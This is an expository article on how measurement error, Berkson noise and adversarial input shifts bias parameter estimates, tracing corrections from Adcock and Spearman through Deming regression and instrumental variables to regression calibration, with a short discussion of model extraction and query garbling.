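# Bias in parameter estimates from noisy or adversarially perturbed inputs, and how to correct it

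## Parameters, bias and the ways an input can be wrong

A parameter is a number in a model that someone estimates from data, such as the slope of a straight line or a weight in a neural network. Most estimation methods assume that the model's inputs are correct, but instruments misread, clerks mistype and people misremember what they ate. Some people also alter inputs on purpose, either to mislead the person fitting the model or to prevent others from copying the model. The estimates can then converge to wrong values, and collecting more data of the same kind will not correct them.

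Statisticians have worked on this problem since the nineteenth century, mostly under the names "measurement error" and "errors in variables", but many researchers who use statistics don't address it. Wu, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment*, counted about 2,000 papers from a two-year period that analysed the health risks of environmental exposures. Only 39 mentioned that the exposure figures might be uncertain, and 15 assessed how the uncertainty affected the results. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error*, say this neglect is partly because a correction requires some outside knowledge of the noise, which researchers often lack.

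### What more data can fix

Suppose that an output y is always twice an input x, so that y = 2x. The parameter is the slope, 2. An analyst who does not know the slope collects pairs of inputs and outputs and applies an estimator, which is a rule for turning data into a guess at a parameter. The commonest estimator for a straight line is least squares. It picks the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line as small as possible, and its slope is

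slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and the outputs, and Σ means a sum over all the points. With inputs 1, 2, 4 and 5 and outputs 2, 4, 8 and 10, the top of the fraction is 20, the bottom is 10, and the slope comes out at 2.

Real outputs do not lie exactly on a line. If each one carries some noise that averages zero, one sample might give a slope of 2.1 and the next 1.9. This random error shrinks as data accumulates. Quadrupling the number of points roughly halves the typical error. Asymptotic bias is the gap between the true parameter and the value the estimator approaches as data grows without limit. Hutcheon, Chiolero and Hanley (2010), in *Random measurement error and regression dilution bias*, write that a larger sample only makes such estimates "more precisely wrong". For example, if the true slope is 2 but the estimator approaches 1.6,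 more data will bring the estimate closer to 1.6.

An estimator with no asymptotic bias is consistent, meaning that its estimates concentrate around the true parameter as the data grows. A consistent estimator can still be biased in small samples. Ridge regression, a variant of least squares that Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague review, deliberately pulls slopes towards zero because a small bias can be worth accepting if the estimates vary much less. If the strength of the pull stays fixed as ordinary data accumulates, this bias shrinks towards zero, unlike the biases that matter here.

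A parameter is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it. If a parameter is not identifiable, no estimator can recover it from the data alone, though outside information might make that possible. For example, in the model y = abx, neither a nor b is identifiable. Both a = 1, b = 2 and a = 4, b = 1/2 give the line y = 2x, so they fit every possible dataset equally well.

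### Four ways for an input to go wrong

Write x for the true input, w for the recorded one and u for noise that averages zero.

Under **classical noise**, the recorded value w = x + u scatters around the true value x, and the error u is independent of x. In the usual example, a single blood-pressure reading differs from the patient's typical pressure by an amount that depends on the cuff, the nurse and the time of day.

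In **Berkson noise**, the true value x scatters around the recorded value w, so x = w + u, with the error u independent of w. Wu and colleagues give the example of researchers assigning an air-monitoring station's reading to everybody in a study, although each person breathes somewhat cleaner or dirtier air. The name comes from Joseph Berkson, who described this kind of noise in 1950. It also occurs in laboratories when a protocol calls for a sample at ten minutes and the technician takes it a few seconds early or late. Sherlock, Boon and colleagues (2026), in *Does Timing Matter?*, call Berkson noise typical of controlled experiments, in which the experimenter sets the input in advance.

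The two formulas contain the same terms, but classical noise is independent of the true input, while Berkson noise is independent of the recorded one. Classical noise therefore makes the recorded inputs more spread out than the true ones, whereas Berkson noise makes them less spread out. As a rule of thumb, Wu and colleagues treat noise as classical if each person has their own measurement, especially one that could be repeated, and as Berkson if a whole group shares one assigned value.

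Neither formula covers every random error. *Addressing complex structures of measurement error arising in the exposure assessment* (2025) also treats noise that multiplies the input, as when an instrument is off by a percentage, and Berkson noise that all the workers at one site share, so that it does not cancel out among them. Noise can also depend on the output, though most of the standard results assume it does not. Sherlock and colleagues recount a study of cervical cancer and a herpes virus in which the less accurate of two tests for the virus was wrong less often for women with the cancer than for women without it.

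In a **worst-case shift**, an adversary changes each input x to w = x + d, choosing d separately for every point to do the most damage. The size of d is at most r, the perturbation radius. Similarly, a market trader whose scales may legally be off by five grams could make them always err by five grams in his favour. Each error would pass inspection, but the errors would not cancel because he chose them all to favour him. One response is adversarial training, which fits a model to inputs already shifted in the most damaging way.

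Under **contamination**, most inputs are recorded correctly (w = x), but the rest can take any value. For example, a clerk might drop a decimal point in one record out of a hundred, or an attacker might add a few invented records to a training set. Least squares handles this badly because it squares the residuals, which gives extreme points a very large weight. Sherlock and colleagues list sensitivity to outliers among its drawbacks.

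The four points from y = 2x are enough to show how differently these errors behave. The random noise in the table is always −1, +1, +1 and −1, so it neither rises nor falls with the inputs it disturbs. This imitates a large sample in which the noise is independent of those inputs.

| What goes wrong | Recorded inputs | Recorded outputs | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 8, 10 | 2.00 |
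| Noise in the outputs | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 5, 9, 9 | 2.00 |
| Classical noise in the inputs | 0, 3, 5, 4 | 2, 4, 8, 10 | 1.43 |
| Berkson noise in the inputs | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0, 6, 10, 8 | 2.00 |
| An adversary shifts each input by up to 1 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 8, 10 | 4.00 |
| One input loses its decimal point (5.0 becomes 50) | 1, 2, 4, 50 | 2, 4, 8, 10 | 0.12 |

The adversary in the table pushed every input towards the middle and doubled the slope. Pushing them all outwards by the same distance would have reduced the slope to 1.23. Random noise of a given size has a predictable effect on a straight-line fit, but the effect of a deliberate shift depends on the adversary's goal.

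### Why noise in the output is harmless and noise in the input is not

At any given input, noise in the output moves some points up and others down but leaves their average unchanged, so it does not bias the slope of a least-squares line. It only adds to the scatter the outputs already had. Hutcheon and colleagues show this with four imaginary patients, relating blood pressure to the mass of the heart's left ventricle. The slope is exactly 1.00 without noise and stays at 1.00 with errors of 10 or 20 units in the heart measurement. Its standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's scatter, rises from 0 to 0.45 with the smaller errors and to 0.89 with the larger ones.

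More data makes up for this kind of error in the outputs. If only 60% of the variation in the recorded outputs is real, a study that would have needed 100 patients needs 100/0.6, or about 167.

Noise in the input moves points sideways, which makes the cloud of points wider but no taller. The fitted line is flatter because it covers the same height over a greater width. When Hutcheon and colleagues added errors of 10 mm Hg to the blood pressures of the same four patients, the slope fell from 1.00 to 0.71. With errors of 20 mm Hg, it fell to 0.38.

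In the table's row for classical noise, the lowest recorded input is 0 and the highest is 5, but the true inputs behind them are 1 and 4. Extreme records tend to be extreme partly by chance, so the true inputs at both ends are closer to the middle. Because the outputs depend on the true inputs, they differ less between the two ends than we would expect from the records, and the fitted slope is too small. Collecting more points doesn't fix this, because the extreme records in the new data also tend to be extreme partly by chance.

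Hutcheon and colleagues cite research on blood pressure taken at home that shows this effect. When the researchers used a single reading per person, each extra mm Hg was associated with a 2.0% higher rate of cardiovascular disease. With the average of eight readings, which contains much less noise, the figure was 3.5%.

Berkson noise does not bias the slope. If the true input is w + u, then y = 2(w + u) = 2w + 2u, so the noise becomes ordinary output noise around a line whose slope is still 2. Sherlock and colleagues simulated both cases with a true slope of 1 and 50 points per dataset. The fitted slopes from a single dataset of each kind did not distinguish the two, since both were 0.84. But the 95% confidence interval under classical noise, 0.73 to 0.96, excluded the true slope, while the wider Berkson interval, 0.44 to 1.23, included it. (The Berkson sample was also an unlucky draw, since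 even a fit to its true inputs gave only 0.87.) Over 1,000 repetitions, the slopes under classical noise were consistently too low, with intervals hardly wider than those from clean data, while the Berkson slopes centred on 1.

The discussion so far covers a straight line with one input. With several inputs or a curved relation, noise can push an estimate either towards zero or away from it. Sherlock and colleagues warn against general statements about curved models.

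Classical noise can also make parameters unidentifiable. Suppose the true inputs are normally distributed with variance 1, the noise is normally distributed with variance 0.25, and y = 2x holds exactly for the true input x. Least squares then converges to a slope of 1.6. The recorded inputs and outputs would have exactly the same distribution if the inputs had variance 1.25 and no noise, the true slope were 1.6, and the outputs had normally distributed noise with variance 0.8. Even with unlimited data, an analyst could not tell whether the slope is 2 or 1.6 without further information, such as the size of the noise or a few points with known true inputs.

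### The trainer and the outsider

Two kinds of people estimate parameters, and input noise reaches them at different moments.

The trainer wants to estimate the true relation between input and output, such as how much heart disease a given rise in blood pressure causes. Usually the noise enters the data before the trainer sees it. For example, if a cuff misreads a patient's blood pressure and the nurse records only that reading, the true pressure is lost. This kind of error is called classical noise, and it biases the estimated slope.

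This holds, at least, for a trainer who cares about the slope itself. For one who only wants to predict outputs from future readings with the same noise, the flatter line is the best straight-line predictor. For example, a clinic that takes one reading per patient, and always will, has no reason to correct the slope.

In what security researchers call model extraction, an outsider tries to infer the parameters of a model that belongs to someone else. The owner keeps the model on a server and answers queries, normally for a fee, and the outsider submits inputs and collects the outputs. Grana (2020), in *Perturbing Inputs to Prevent Model Stealing*, lists some motives. The outsider may want to avoid paying per query or sending sensitive data over a network, or the parameter may be valuable in itself, as when it measures how much an online advertisement raises sales. *Information Laundering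 for Model Privacy* (2020) describes model extraction as a contest between Alice, who owns a model, and Bob, who tries to reconstruct it from queries.

Owners can defend their models with noise, most obviously by adding it to the answers. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) points out that an outsider must then submit more queries or accept a less accurate copy. This does not hide the parameters, though. For the outsider the added noise is output noise, and Grana observes that an outsider who queries often enough will average away any noise with mean zero.

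So the owner might instead alter each query before the model processes it. Grana calls the rule for doing this a garbling function, and judges it by the asymptotic bias defined above, the gap between the true parameters and what the outsider's estimate converges to. But the outsider wrote the query and knows it exactly. Suppose the hidden model is y = 2x, the outsider submits 3, and the owner adds 0.4 and returns 6.8. The recorded input w, here 3, is fixed before the owner adds the noise u, and the input the model processes, w + u, scatters around it. If the owner draws the noise independently of the query, this is Berkson noise. The answers are 2w + 2u, and an outsider who fits a line to enough of them recovers the slope of 2.

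An experimenter who sets a dose or a sampling time also avoids bias, whether or not they are training a model, because the noise again enters after the input is recorded. This holds only if the model is linear. If the hidden model squares its input, the answers to a query w average w² plus the variance of the noise, so the outsider's fitted curve has the wrong constant term. To bias the slope of a linear model, an owner has to make the alteration depend on the query. Grana's garbling function does this by shifting large queries further, on average, than small ones.

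## 1878 to 1950: random noise in the inputs of a straight-line fit

In 1877 and 1878 R. J. Adcock, an Illinois attorney, published three short papers in *The Analyst* on fitting lines to points. He allowed for errors in both coordinates, so he measured each point's perpendicular distance from the line instead of the vertical distance used in ordinary least squares. *A note on the history of regression* (Finney, 1996) recounts that he showed the best such line passes through the points' centre of gravity. He then published an incorrect formula for its slope and made a large arithmetical error in a three-point example. C. H. Kummell corrected the formula in 1879. The statistician Karl Pearson posed nearly the same problem in 1901, apparently without knowing of Adcock's work.

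Adcock's line recovers the true slope only if the input noise has the same variance as the output noise. Most later corrections also need information about the noise that isn't in the data. The algebra of the ordinary least-squares slope shows why.

### How far the slope falls

Suppose y = βx + e, where β is the true slope and e is noise in the output, and the analyst records w = x + u instead of x, where u is noise in the input. Assume that x, u and e are independent, and measure every variable from its own average, so that the intercept drops out. The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their averages. With unlimited data, the least-squares slope approaches cov(w, y) / var(w).

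On the top of this fraction, cov(x + u, βx + e) = β var(x), because every product involving u or e averages to zero. On the bottom, var(x + u) = var(x) + var(u). The noise therefore enlarges the bottom and leaves the top alone, and the fitted slope approaches

β × var(x) / (var(x) + var(u)).

The fraction that multiplies β is the attenuation factor. It depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio, var(x) / var(u).

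| Signal-to-noise ratio | Attenuation factor | Fitted slope if the true slope is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The four points of the previous section fit the formula. Their true inputs had variance 2.5 and the classical noise had variance 1, so the slope fell from 2 to 2 × 2.5/3.5, or 1.43. The four imaginary patients of Hutcheon and colleagues fit it too. Their slope of 0.71 with errors of 10 mm Hg implies that the true pressures had a variance of about 250. With errors of 20 mm Hg, the formula then gives 250/(250 + 400), which matches the 0.38 that Hutcheon and colleagues found.

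Attenuation depends on the spread of the true values as well as on the instrument, because var(x) appears in the factor. If a cuff's errors have variance 1, the fitted slope will shrink by a quarter in a study of people whose true pressures have variance 3, and by half in a more uniform group with variance 1. Two such studies could report different slopes for the same underlying relation.

*An Overview of Linear Structural Models in Errors in Variables Regression* (Gillard, 2010) explains the same problem by substituting w − u for x, which gives y = βw + (e − βu). Least squares is consistent only if the noise term, here in brackets, is uncorrelated with the input w. The two are correlated because both contain u.

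The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the same effect for correlations in 1904 and called it attenuation. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Independent errors leave the covariance unchanged but increase the standard deviations, so the observed correlation is too close to zero. Noise in the output therefore weakens the correlation too, although it does not bias the slope. The statistician Udny Yule derived the result in a few lines in his textbook, *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*, and pointed out that making more observations would not remove the error.

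### Noise in one input changes the coefficient of another

With several inputs, the variances become matrices. Let Σx hold the variances and covariances of the true inputs, Σu those of the noise, and β the list of true coefficients. By the same steps, the covariances between the recorded inputs and the output are Σx β, the recorded inputs have the covariance matrix Σx + Σu, and the fitted coefficients approach

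(Σx + Σu)⁻¹ Σx β.

Take two inputs with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Only the first affects the output, so the true coefficients are (1, 0). The analyst records the second exactly, but noise of variance 1 disturbs the first. Then Σx + Σu has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and 0.6 off it, while Σx β is (1, 0.6). The determinant is 2 × 1 − 0.6², or 1.64, and the coefficients are

- first input: (1 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.6) / 1.64 = 0.39
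- second input: (2 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 1) / 1.64 = 0.37.

The second input has no effect on the output, but it now appears to matter almost as much as the first, which produces the whole effect. Noise partly obscures the first input's true value, and least squares uses the information the second input carries about that value to predict the output.

The first coefficient is also lower than the 0.50 in the table for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. The second input explains 0.6² = 0.36 of the first input's variance, which leaves 0.64, but the noise still has variance 1. The attenuation factor is therefore 0.64/1.64, or about 0.39. Adding clean inputs correlated with a noisy one shrinks the noisy input's coefficient further.

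The bias can reverse a sign. If the second input had a true coefficient of −0.3, the fit would estimate it as +0.07. This problem arose in an evaluation of Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor children. The evaluation adjusted for family background using imperfect measures, and it seemed to show that the programme did harm. Children in the programme came from poorer families, so the incomplete adjustment attributed part of the effect of poverty to the programme. Re-analyses in 1977 and 1978 that allowed for the measurement error ruled out harm, and the dispute narrowed to whether one version of the programme had helped one group of children.

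### Three equations and four unknowns

Return to a single input. An analyst with unlimited data can calculate two variances and a covariance, which Gillard relates to the unknowns by three equations:

- var(w) = var(x) + var(u)
- cov(w, y) = β var(x)
- var(y) = β² var(x) + var(e)

The four unknowns are the slope, the variance of the true inputs and the two noise variances. The three equations therefore have many solutions, and the analyst needs a fourth fact to choose among them.

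They do limit the slope, since no variance can be negative. If the slope is positive, it lies between cov(w, y)/var(w), which is the least-squares slope, and var(y)/cov(w, y), which is the reciprocal of the slope from regressing the input on the output. The lower limit is correct if all the noise is in the output, and the upper limit if it is all in the input. Aldrich, in *Reiersøl, Geary and the Idea of Instrumental Variables*, credits these limits to the statistician Corrado Gini and the economist Ragnar Frisch. In the previous section's example of normal data with two explanations, var(w) was 1.25, cov(w, y) was 2 and var(y) was 4, so the limits are 1.6 and 2, the two slopes the analyst could not tell apart. Every slope between them fits equally well.

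**Subtracting a known noise variance.** If the analyst knows var(u), the first two equations give

β = cov(w, y) / (var(w) − var(u)).

For the four noisy points, the covariance is 5 and the recorded variance is 3.5, so the corrected slope is 5/(3.5 − 1), or 2. With several inputs, the correction subtracts Σu from the covariance matrix of the recorded inputs and inverts the result. In the example above, this returns the coefficients to (1, 0).

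The correction is sensitive to errors in the assumed noise variance. Suppose the true slope is 2 and both var(x) and var(u) are 1, so that the covariance and the recorded variance are both 2. Assuming a noise variance of 0.8 gives a slope of 1.67, and assuming 1.2 gives 2.50. Overstating the noise variance causes a larger error than understating it by the same amount, because the denominator, the recorded variance minus the assumed noise variance, gets closer to zero. If the assumed noise variance exceeds the recorded variance, which can happen by chance in a small sample, the estimated slope changes sign.

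Correcting the slope removes the bias but cannot recover the information lost to noise. Corrected slopes also vary more from sample to sample than uncorrected ones. If the attenuation factor is known to be 0.5, dividing by it doubles both the slope and its standard error.

The noise variance is often unknown, but measuring the same people twice gives an estimate of it. Let the two readings be w₁ = x + u₁ and w₂ = x + u₂, where x is the true value and the errors are independent with equal variance var(u). The true value cancels from the difference w₁ − w₂, which has variance 2 var(u), so half of that variance estimates var(u). The correlation between the readings is var(x)/(var(x) + var(u)), which is the attenuation factor. Only some of the people need a second reading, provided they are typical of the rest. Averaging readings also reduces the noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, averaging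 three readings raises the ratio to 3 and the attenuation factor from 0.50 to 0.75.

Spearman used repeated measurements to correct correlations. His formula divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two variables' reliabilities. A variable's reliability is the correlation between two measurements of it. If the observed correlation is 0.3 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, the corrected correlation is 0.3/√(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.5.

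Spearman (1910) reported critics' objection that practice or fatigue may change a person between two psychological tests, so that the second no longer measures the same function as the first. He replied that he had already raised a similar point in his original paper. The objection is sound when people do change between tests, because the analyst then mistakes the change for noise and corrects too much. If both readings share an error, for example because a nurse uses the same badly fitting cuff twice, they agree more closely, so the analyst overestimates their accuracy and corrects too little.

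### Noise on both axes

Kummell's version of Adcock's method requires the analyst to know only the ratio δ = var(e)/var(u), not the noise variances themselves. According to Gillard, Kummell thought that most experienced practitioners know their errors well enough to agree on a value for this ratio. The method is now called Deming regression, after the American statistician W. Edwards Deming, whose 1943 book *Statistical Adjustment of Data* made it popular.

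The slope follows from the same three equations. The second gives var(x) = cov(w, y)/β. Putting this into the other two gives

- var(u) = var(w) − cov(w, y)/β
- var(e) = var(y) − β cov(w, y).

Setting var(e) equal to δ var(u) and multiplying through by β leaves a quadratic equation in β. The root with the same sign as the covariance is

β = [D + √(D² + 4δ cov(w, y)²)] / (2 cov(w, y)), where D = var(y) − δ var(w).

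Suppose the true slope is 2 and the true inputs and both kinds of noise have variance 1. Then var(w) = 2, cov(w, y) = 2 and var(y) = 5. With δ = 1, D is 3 and the slope is (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Least squares would give 1. When δ = 1, the method is the same as Adcock's, which minimises the sum of squared perpendicular distances from the points to the line. For other ratios, it estimates a true input for every point along with the slope, and weights the horizontal and vertical distances according to the size of the noise in each direction. LatentNN, a recent method for neural networks, also estimates the true inputs together with the model's parameters.

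Deming regression may be misnamed. Hey and Hey (1960), in *Fitting ν Linear Relations to n Variables all liable to Error*, objected that Deming's book ignored how the weights change with the slope of the fitted line, and so produced only a weighted regression.

The ratio δ is easiest to justify when both axes record the same kind of measurement. Finney came across Adcock through a World Health Organization procedure for calibrating thromboplastins, preparations that laboratories use to test how fast blood clots. A laboratory times the clotting of paired blood samples, using the standard preparation in one and the new preparation in the other. The logarithms of both times commonly have the same error distribution, so δ = 1 is reasonable.

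In most regressions it is much less so, because e contains more than measurement error. People with identical blood pressures have hearts of different sizes, and this natural scatter counts as output noise even if the heart measurements are perfect. Suppose both instruments in the example have errors of variance 1, but the outputs also scatter around the line with variance 3. The correct ratio is then 4. An analyst who compares only the instruments will use 1 and get a slope of 3.30, which is further from the true slope of 2 than the uncorrected slope of 1.

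Changing the units, say from grams to kilograms, also changes the ratio δ. Wald and others criticised fitting by right-angle distances because the fitted line depends on the units, but Gillard notes that this happens only if the analyst does not rescale δ.

Fisheries biologists who did not know the ratio often used geometric mean regression, whose slope is √(var(y)/var(w)), with the sign of the covariance. This slope is correct only if δ equals β², and there is rarely a reason why it should. In the example without natural scatter, the formula gives 1.58. Gillard recounts that the biologist W. E. Ricker promoted the method, while the statisticians Sprent and Dolby discouraged it because of the assumption about δ, though they sympathised with biologists who had nothing better.

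### Grouping and instruments

In 1940 Abraham Wald proposed a method that makes no assumption about the noise variances. The analyst sorts the points by input, splits them into a lower and an upper half, and draws a line through the centres of the two halves. If the noise is independent of which half a point falls into, it averages out within each half.

The four noisy points are an ideal case for the method, because no error was large enough to move a point into the wrong half and the errors within each half cancelled. The lower half has recorded inputs 0 and 3, and the upper half has 4 and 5. The average inputs are 1.5 and 4.5 and the average outputs are 3 and 9, so the slope is (9 − 3)/(4.5 − 1.5) = 2.

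Normally, though, the analyst has to sort by the recorded inputs, and points with positive errors are more likely to land in the upper half. Wald argued that the difference was approximately negligible. But according to Gillard, Pakes later showed that the method generally underestimates the slope unless the noise is too small to change the order of the inputs much. If the inputs and the noise are both normal, Wald's line approaches the same slope as least squares. The average true input among points recorded at w is then w times the attenuation factor, so the true gap between the halves is smaller than the recorded gap by that same factor.

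An instrument avoids this difficulty. It is a third variable z that is correlated with the true input but not with the noise in either the input or the output. Then cov(z, y) = β cov(z, x), because z is uncorrelated with e, and cov(z, w) = cov(z, x), because z is uncorrelated with u. Dividing one by the other gives

β = cov(z, y) / cov(z, w).

The analyst doesn't need to know either noise variance or their ratio. A second reading of the same input can serve as the instrument, as long as its errors are independent of those in the first reading and in the output. Wald's grouping also fits the formula, with z equal to 1 in the upper half and −1 in the lower half, but it fails because the analyst builds z from the noisy recorded inputs. Sorting the patients by a second blood-pressure reading would fix this.

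Olav Reiersøl, a Norwegian statistician, later wrote that he and the Irish statistician Roy Geary had introduced the idea independently, in 1941 and 1943. Aldrich found something like the modern estimator in Geary's paper but little of it in Reiersøl's, which was mostly about putting bounds on slopes. He dates the method's real beginning to a 1949 paper by Geary. Both men worked on economic data, where past values are natural candidates for instruments. A country's income last year is correlated with its income this year, and the errors in the two records may be unrelated.

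The weak point is the assumption that z is uncorrelated with the noise. The analyst can check from the data whether z is correlated with w, but cannot check whether it is correlated with the noise when there is only one instrument. If the statistical office uses the same faulty method every year, for example, last year's error will resemble this year's. If the instrument is only weakly correlated with the input, cov(z, w) is close to zero, and small errors in it cause large changes in the estimated slope. Gillard says that good instruments are difficult to obtain in practice.

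### Why normal data cannot reveal the slope

The three equations use only variances and covariances. Other features of the data's distribution, such as its skewness, can sometimes supply the missing fact, and *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersøl, 1950) showed when.

If the true inputs and both kinds of noise are normal, so are the recorded inputs and outputs. Two averages, two variances and a covariance completely describe a normal distribution of two variables, so the data can't provide a fourth equation. Koopmans and Reiersøl also let the input noise and the output noise be correlated. Then even the limits of Gini and Frisch no longer hold, and any slope is compatible with the data, provided the variance of the true inputs is small enough.

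This changes when the true inputs are not normally distributed. Suppose the true input takes only two values and the noise is normal. On a graph, the recorded points form two clouds. The noise widens the clouds but does not move their centres, which lie on the true line. With enough data, an analyst can locate both centres and draw the line through them without knowing how large the noise is.

The general method uses averages of triple products. Measure each variable from its average again. For normal noise that is independent of x,

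- the average of w²y is β times the average of x³
- the average of wy² is β² times the average of x³.

Dividing the second by the first gives β. For example, let x be 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, and let y = 2x. The average of x³ is 8/3 − 2/3 = 2, so the two triple products average 4 and 8. Their ratio is the true slope of 2, however large the noise. Least squares would give 1 if the noise had the same variance as the input.

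This works because a normal distribution is symmetric, so any lopsidedness in the data must come from the true inputs. If these are symmetric but not normal, the average of x³ is zero and the ratio is useless, but similar formulas based on fourth or higher powers, which Geary had used in 1942, can replace it. Reiersøl (1950), in *Identifiability of a Linear Relation between Variables Which Are Subject to Error*, also treated noise that is independent in the two variables but not necessarily normal. In that case the slope can be identifiable even with normal inputs, if the noise in each variable has no normal component.

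However, identifiability assumes unlimited data, and real samples may be far too small to exploit it. Averages of cubes and fourth powers are unstable because a few extreme points dominate them. Gillard describes simulations by van Montfort and colleagues in which the best estimator of this type performed well with 50 points, while third-power estimators performed badly with 25. The method also divides by a number close to zero if the inputs are nearly normally distributed.

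Koopmans and Reiersøl point out that an analyst can in principle test whether the recorded data are normal, and so whether the slope is identifiable in their model. But they warn against choosing assumptions in order to make a parameter identifiable. They write that "scientific honesty" requires the model to rest on prior knowledge of the subject. The assumption that the noise is normal needs particular care, since lopsided noise would distort the triple products.

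### Berkson's case

Also in 1950, Joseph Berkson, an American physician and statistician, published "Are There Two Regressions?", on the kind of noise now named after him. If w is the experimenter's setting and x = w + u is the true input, the model becomes

y = βw + (βu + e).

The noise in brackets adds β² var(u) to the scatter around the line, but it is uncorrelated with w, so the least-squares slope still approaches β.

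This result requires the error to have the same average at every setting. If a pump delivers on average 90% of the dose on its dial, then x = 0.9w + u, and the fitted slope is 0.9β. This slope correctly describes the effect of changing the dial setting, but not the effect of the drug itself.

Correcting for classical noise when the noise is Berkson noise biases an estimate that was unbiased. If the settings have variance 2, the noise has variance 1 and the true slope is 2, least squares gives 2, but an analyst who subtracts the noise variance from the variance of the settings gets 2 × 2/(2 − 1) = 4. When the variables are normally distributed, the two kinds of noise can produce data that look exactly alike, so the analyst has to find out how the records were made. Curved models need other corrections, such as the simulation method SIMEX, which statisticians developed later.

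### When the wrong slope predicts better

The main objection to all these corrections is that the uncorrected line predicts better if future inputs will carry the same noise as the old ones. The clinic in the previous section is an example, because it always takes one reading per patient.

Suppose y = 2x and the observed input is w = x + u, where the true input x and the noise u each have variance 1. The uncorrected slope is 1, so the prediction is w, the error is x − u, and the mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. The corrected slope is 2, so the prediction is 2w, the error is −2u, and the mean squared error is 4. This is no better than ignoring the input and always predicting the average output, since the outputs have variance 4.

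For any slope b, the mean squared error is (2 − b)² + b² var(u), where var(u) is now the variance of the noise in the future inputs. A steeper line follows the true input more closely but also magnifies the noise. When the noise has variance 1, the error is smallest at b = 1, which is the slope least squares gives without any information about the noise.

The advantage can disappear when the amount of noise changes. For example, a trial may average several blood-pressure readings per patient while an ordinary clinic takes one, or the other way round. The table shows the errors from fitting the line to inputs with noise of variance 1 and then applying it to inputs with other amounts of noise.

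| Noise variance in future inputs | Error with the uncorrected slope, 1 | Error with the true slope, 2 | Best slope | Error with the best slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 (average of four readings) | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.0 | 0.00 |

The best slope for each row is the true slope times the attenuation factor for the new noise, so an analyst who knows the true slope can work out a good predictor for any amount of noise. The uncorrected slope suits only the conditions that produced it, including the spread of the true inputs. If a clinic begins to see a more varied group of patients, with true inputs of variance 4, the best slope rises from 1 to 1.6 even if the readings are as noisy as before.

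The uncorrected slope also does not give the effect of changing the true input. If a drug lowers every patient's true input by 1, the outputs fall by 2, regardless of measurement error, but the uncorrected slope predicts a fall of only 1.

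## 1980 to 2017: corrections for logistic, nonlinear and high-dimensional models

Dividing the estimated slope by the attenuation factor corrects a straight-line fit with one noisy input. From about 1980, statisticians developed corrections for logistic, nonlinear and high-dimensional models. Logistic models predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient has a heart attack. Nonlinear models can describe risks that rise faster at high doses than at low ones. High-dimensional models have many inputs, and a study of gene activity may record more inputs per patient than it has patients. Nearly all the corrections require the analyst to know or estimate the variance of the noise, and some require its whole distribution.

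### What noise does to a curve

Take the curve y = x + x². Suppose the true inputs are normal with average 3 and variance 1, and the recorded input w contains classical normal noise of variance 1, so that the attenuation factor is 0.5. Among people with the same record w, the true input averages (w + 3)/2, halfway between the record and the overall average, and scatters around that value with variance 0.5. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so the average output at w is

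(w + 3)/2 + (w + 3)²/4 + 0.5 = 4.25 + 2w + 0.25w².

Fitting a quadratic to unlimited data gives these coefficients. The coefficient of the square falls from 1 to 0.25, but the coefficient of the input doubles from 1 to 2. Noise flattens the parabola around the average input, halving its slope there from 7 to 3.5, just as it would halve the slope of a straight line. The coefficient of the input doubles because it is the slope at an input of zero, where the flattened parabola is steeper than the true one because its lowest point is further to the left.

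Logistic regression is the usual model for outputs that are either 0 or 1. It sets the probability that y = 1 to

L(a + βx), where L(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

The function L is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If noise makes its argument scatter normally around m with standard deviation s, the observed frequency of 1s is the average of L over that scatter. The average has no simple exact formula, but a good approximation is

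L(m / √(1 + πs²/8)).

The approximation works because the logistic curve L nearly coincides with the cumulative normal curve Φ after rescaling the horizontal axis. Their slopes at zero, 1/4 for L(t) and c/√(2π) for Φ(ct), match if c² = π/8. Averaging Φ(ct) over normal noise gives exactly Φ(cm/√(1 + c²s²)), because the sum of two independent normal variables is normal, with their variances added. Replacing Φ(ct) with L(t) then gives the formula. With m = 2 and s = 2, for example, the true average is 0.775 and the formula gives 0.777. Without the noise, the probability would be 0.881.

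Suppose the true slope is 2 and the intercept is 0, and the true inputs (now with average 0) and the classical noise both have variance 1. Given a recorded value w, the true input x has average 0.5w and variance 0.5, so 2x has average w and variance 2. The formula divides w by √(1 + 2π/8), or 1.34, so the fitted slope is about 0.75. Linear attenuation alone would have reduced the slope to 1. The rest of the reduction comes from the remaining scatter in the true input, which affects the slope only because the model is curved.

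Berkson noise therefore also biases a logistic slope, although it does not bias a linear one. In the same example, Berkson noise of variance 1 gives s = 2 and a slope of about 1.25. This bias matters for model owners who add noise to queries. If the true slope is small, s is also small, and the curvature has little effect. With a true slope of 0.5 and the same classical noise, the fitted slope is 0.244, compared with 0.25 from linear attenuation.

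### Regression calibration

The simplest general correction replaces each recorded input with the average true input among people with that record. Epidemiologists took up this method, regression calibration, in the 1980s. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how the average true input depends on the recorded one, from a validation sample or from repeated readings.
2. Replace every record with this average. In the quadratic example, a person recorded at 5 gets (5 + 3)/2 = 4.
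3. Fit the model to the replaced inputs in the usual way.
4. Repeat all three steps on many random resamples of the data to get standard errors, since the usual formula ignores the uncertainty from the first step.

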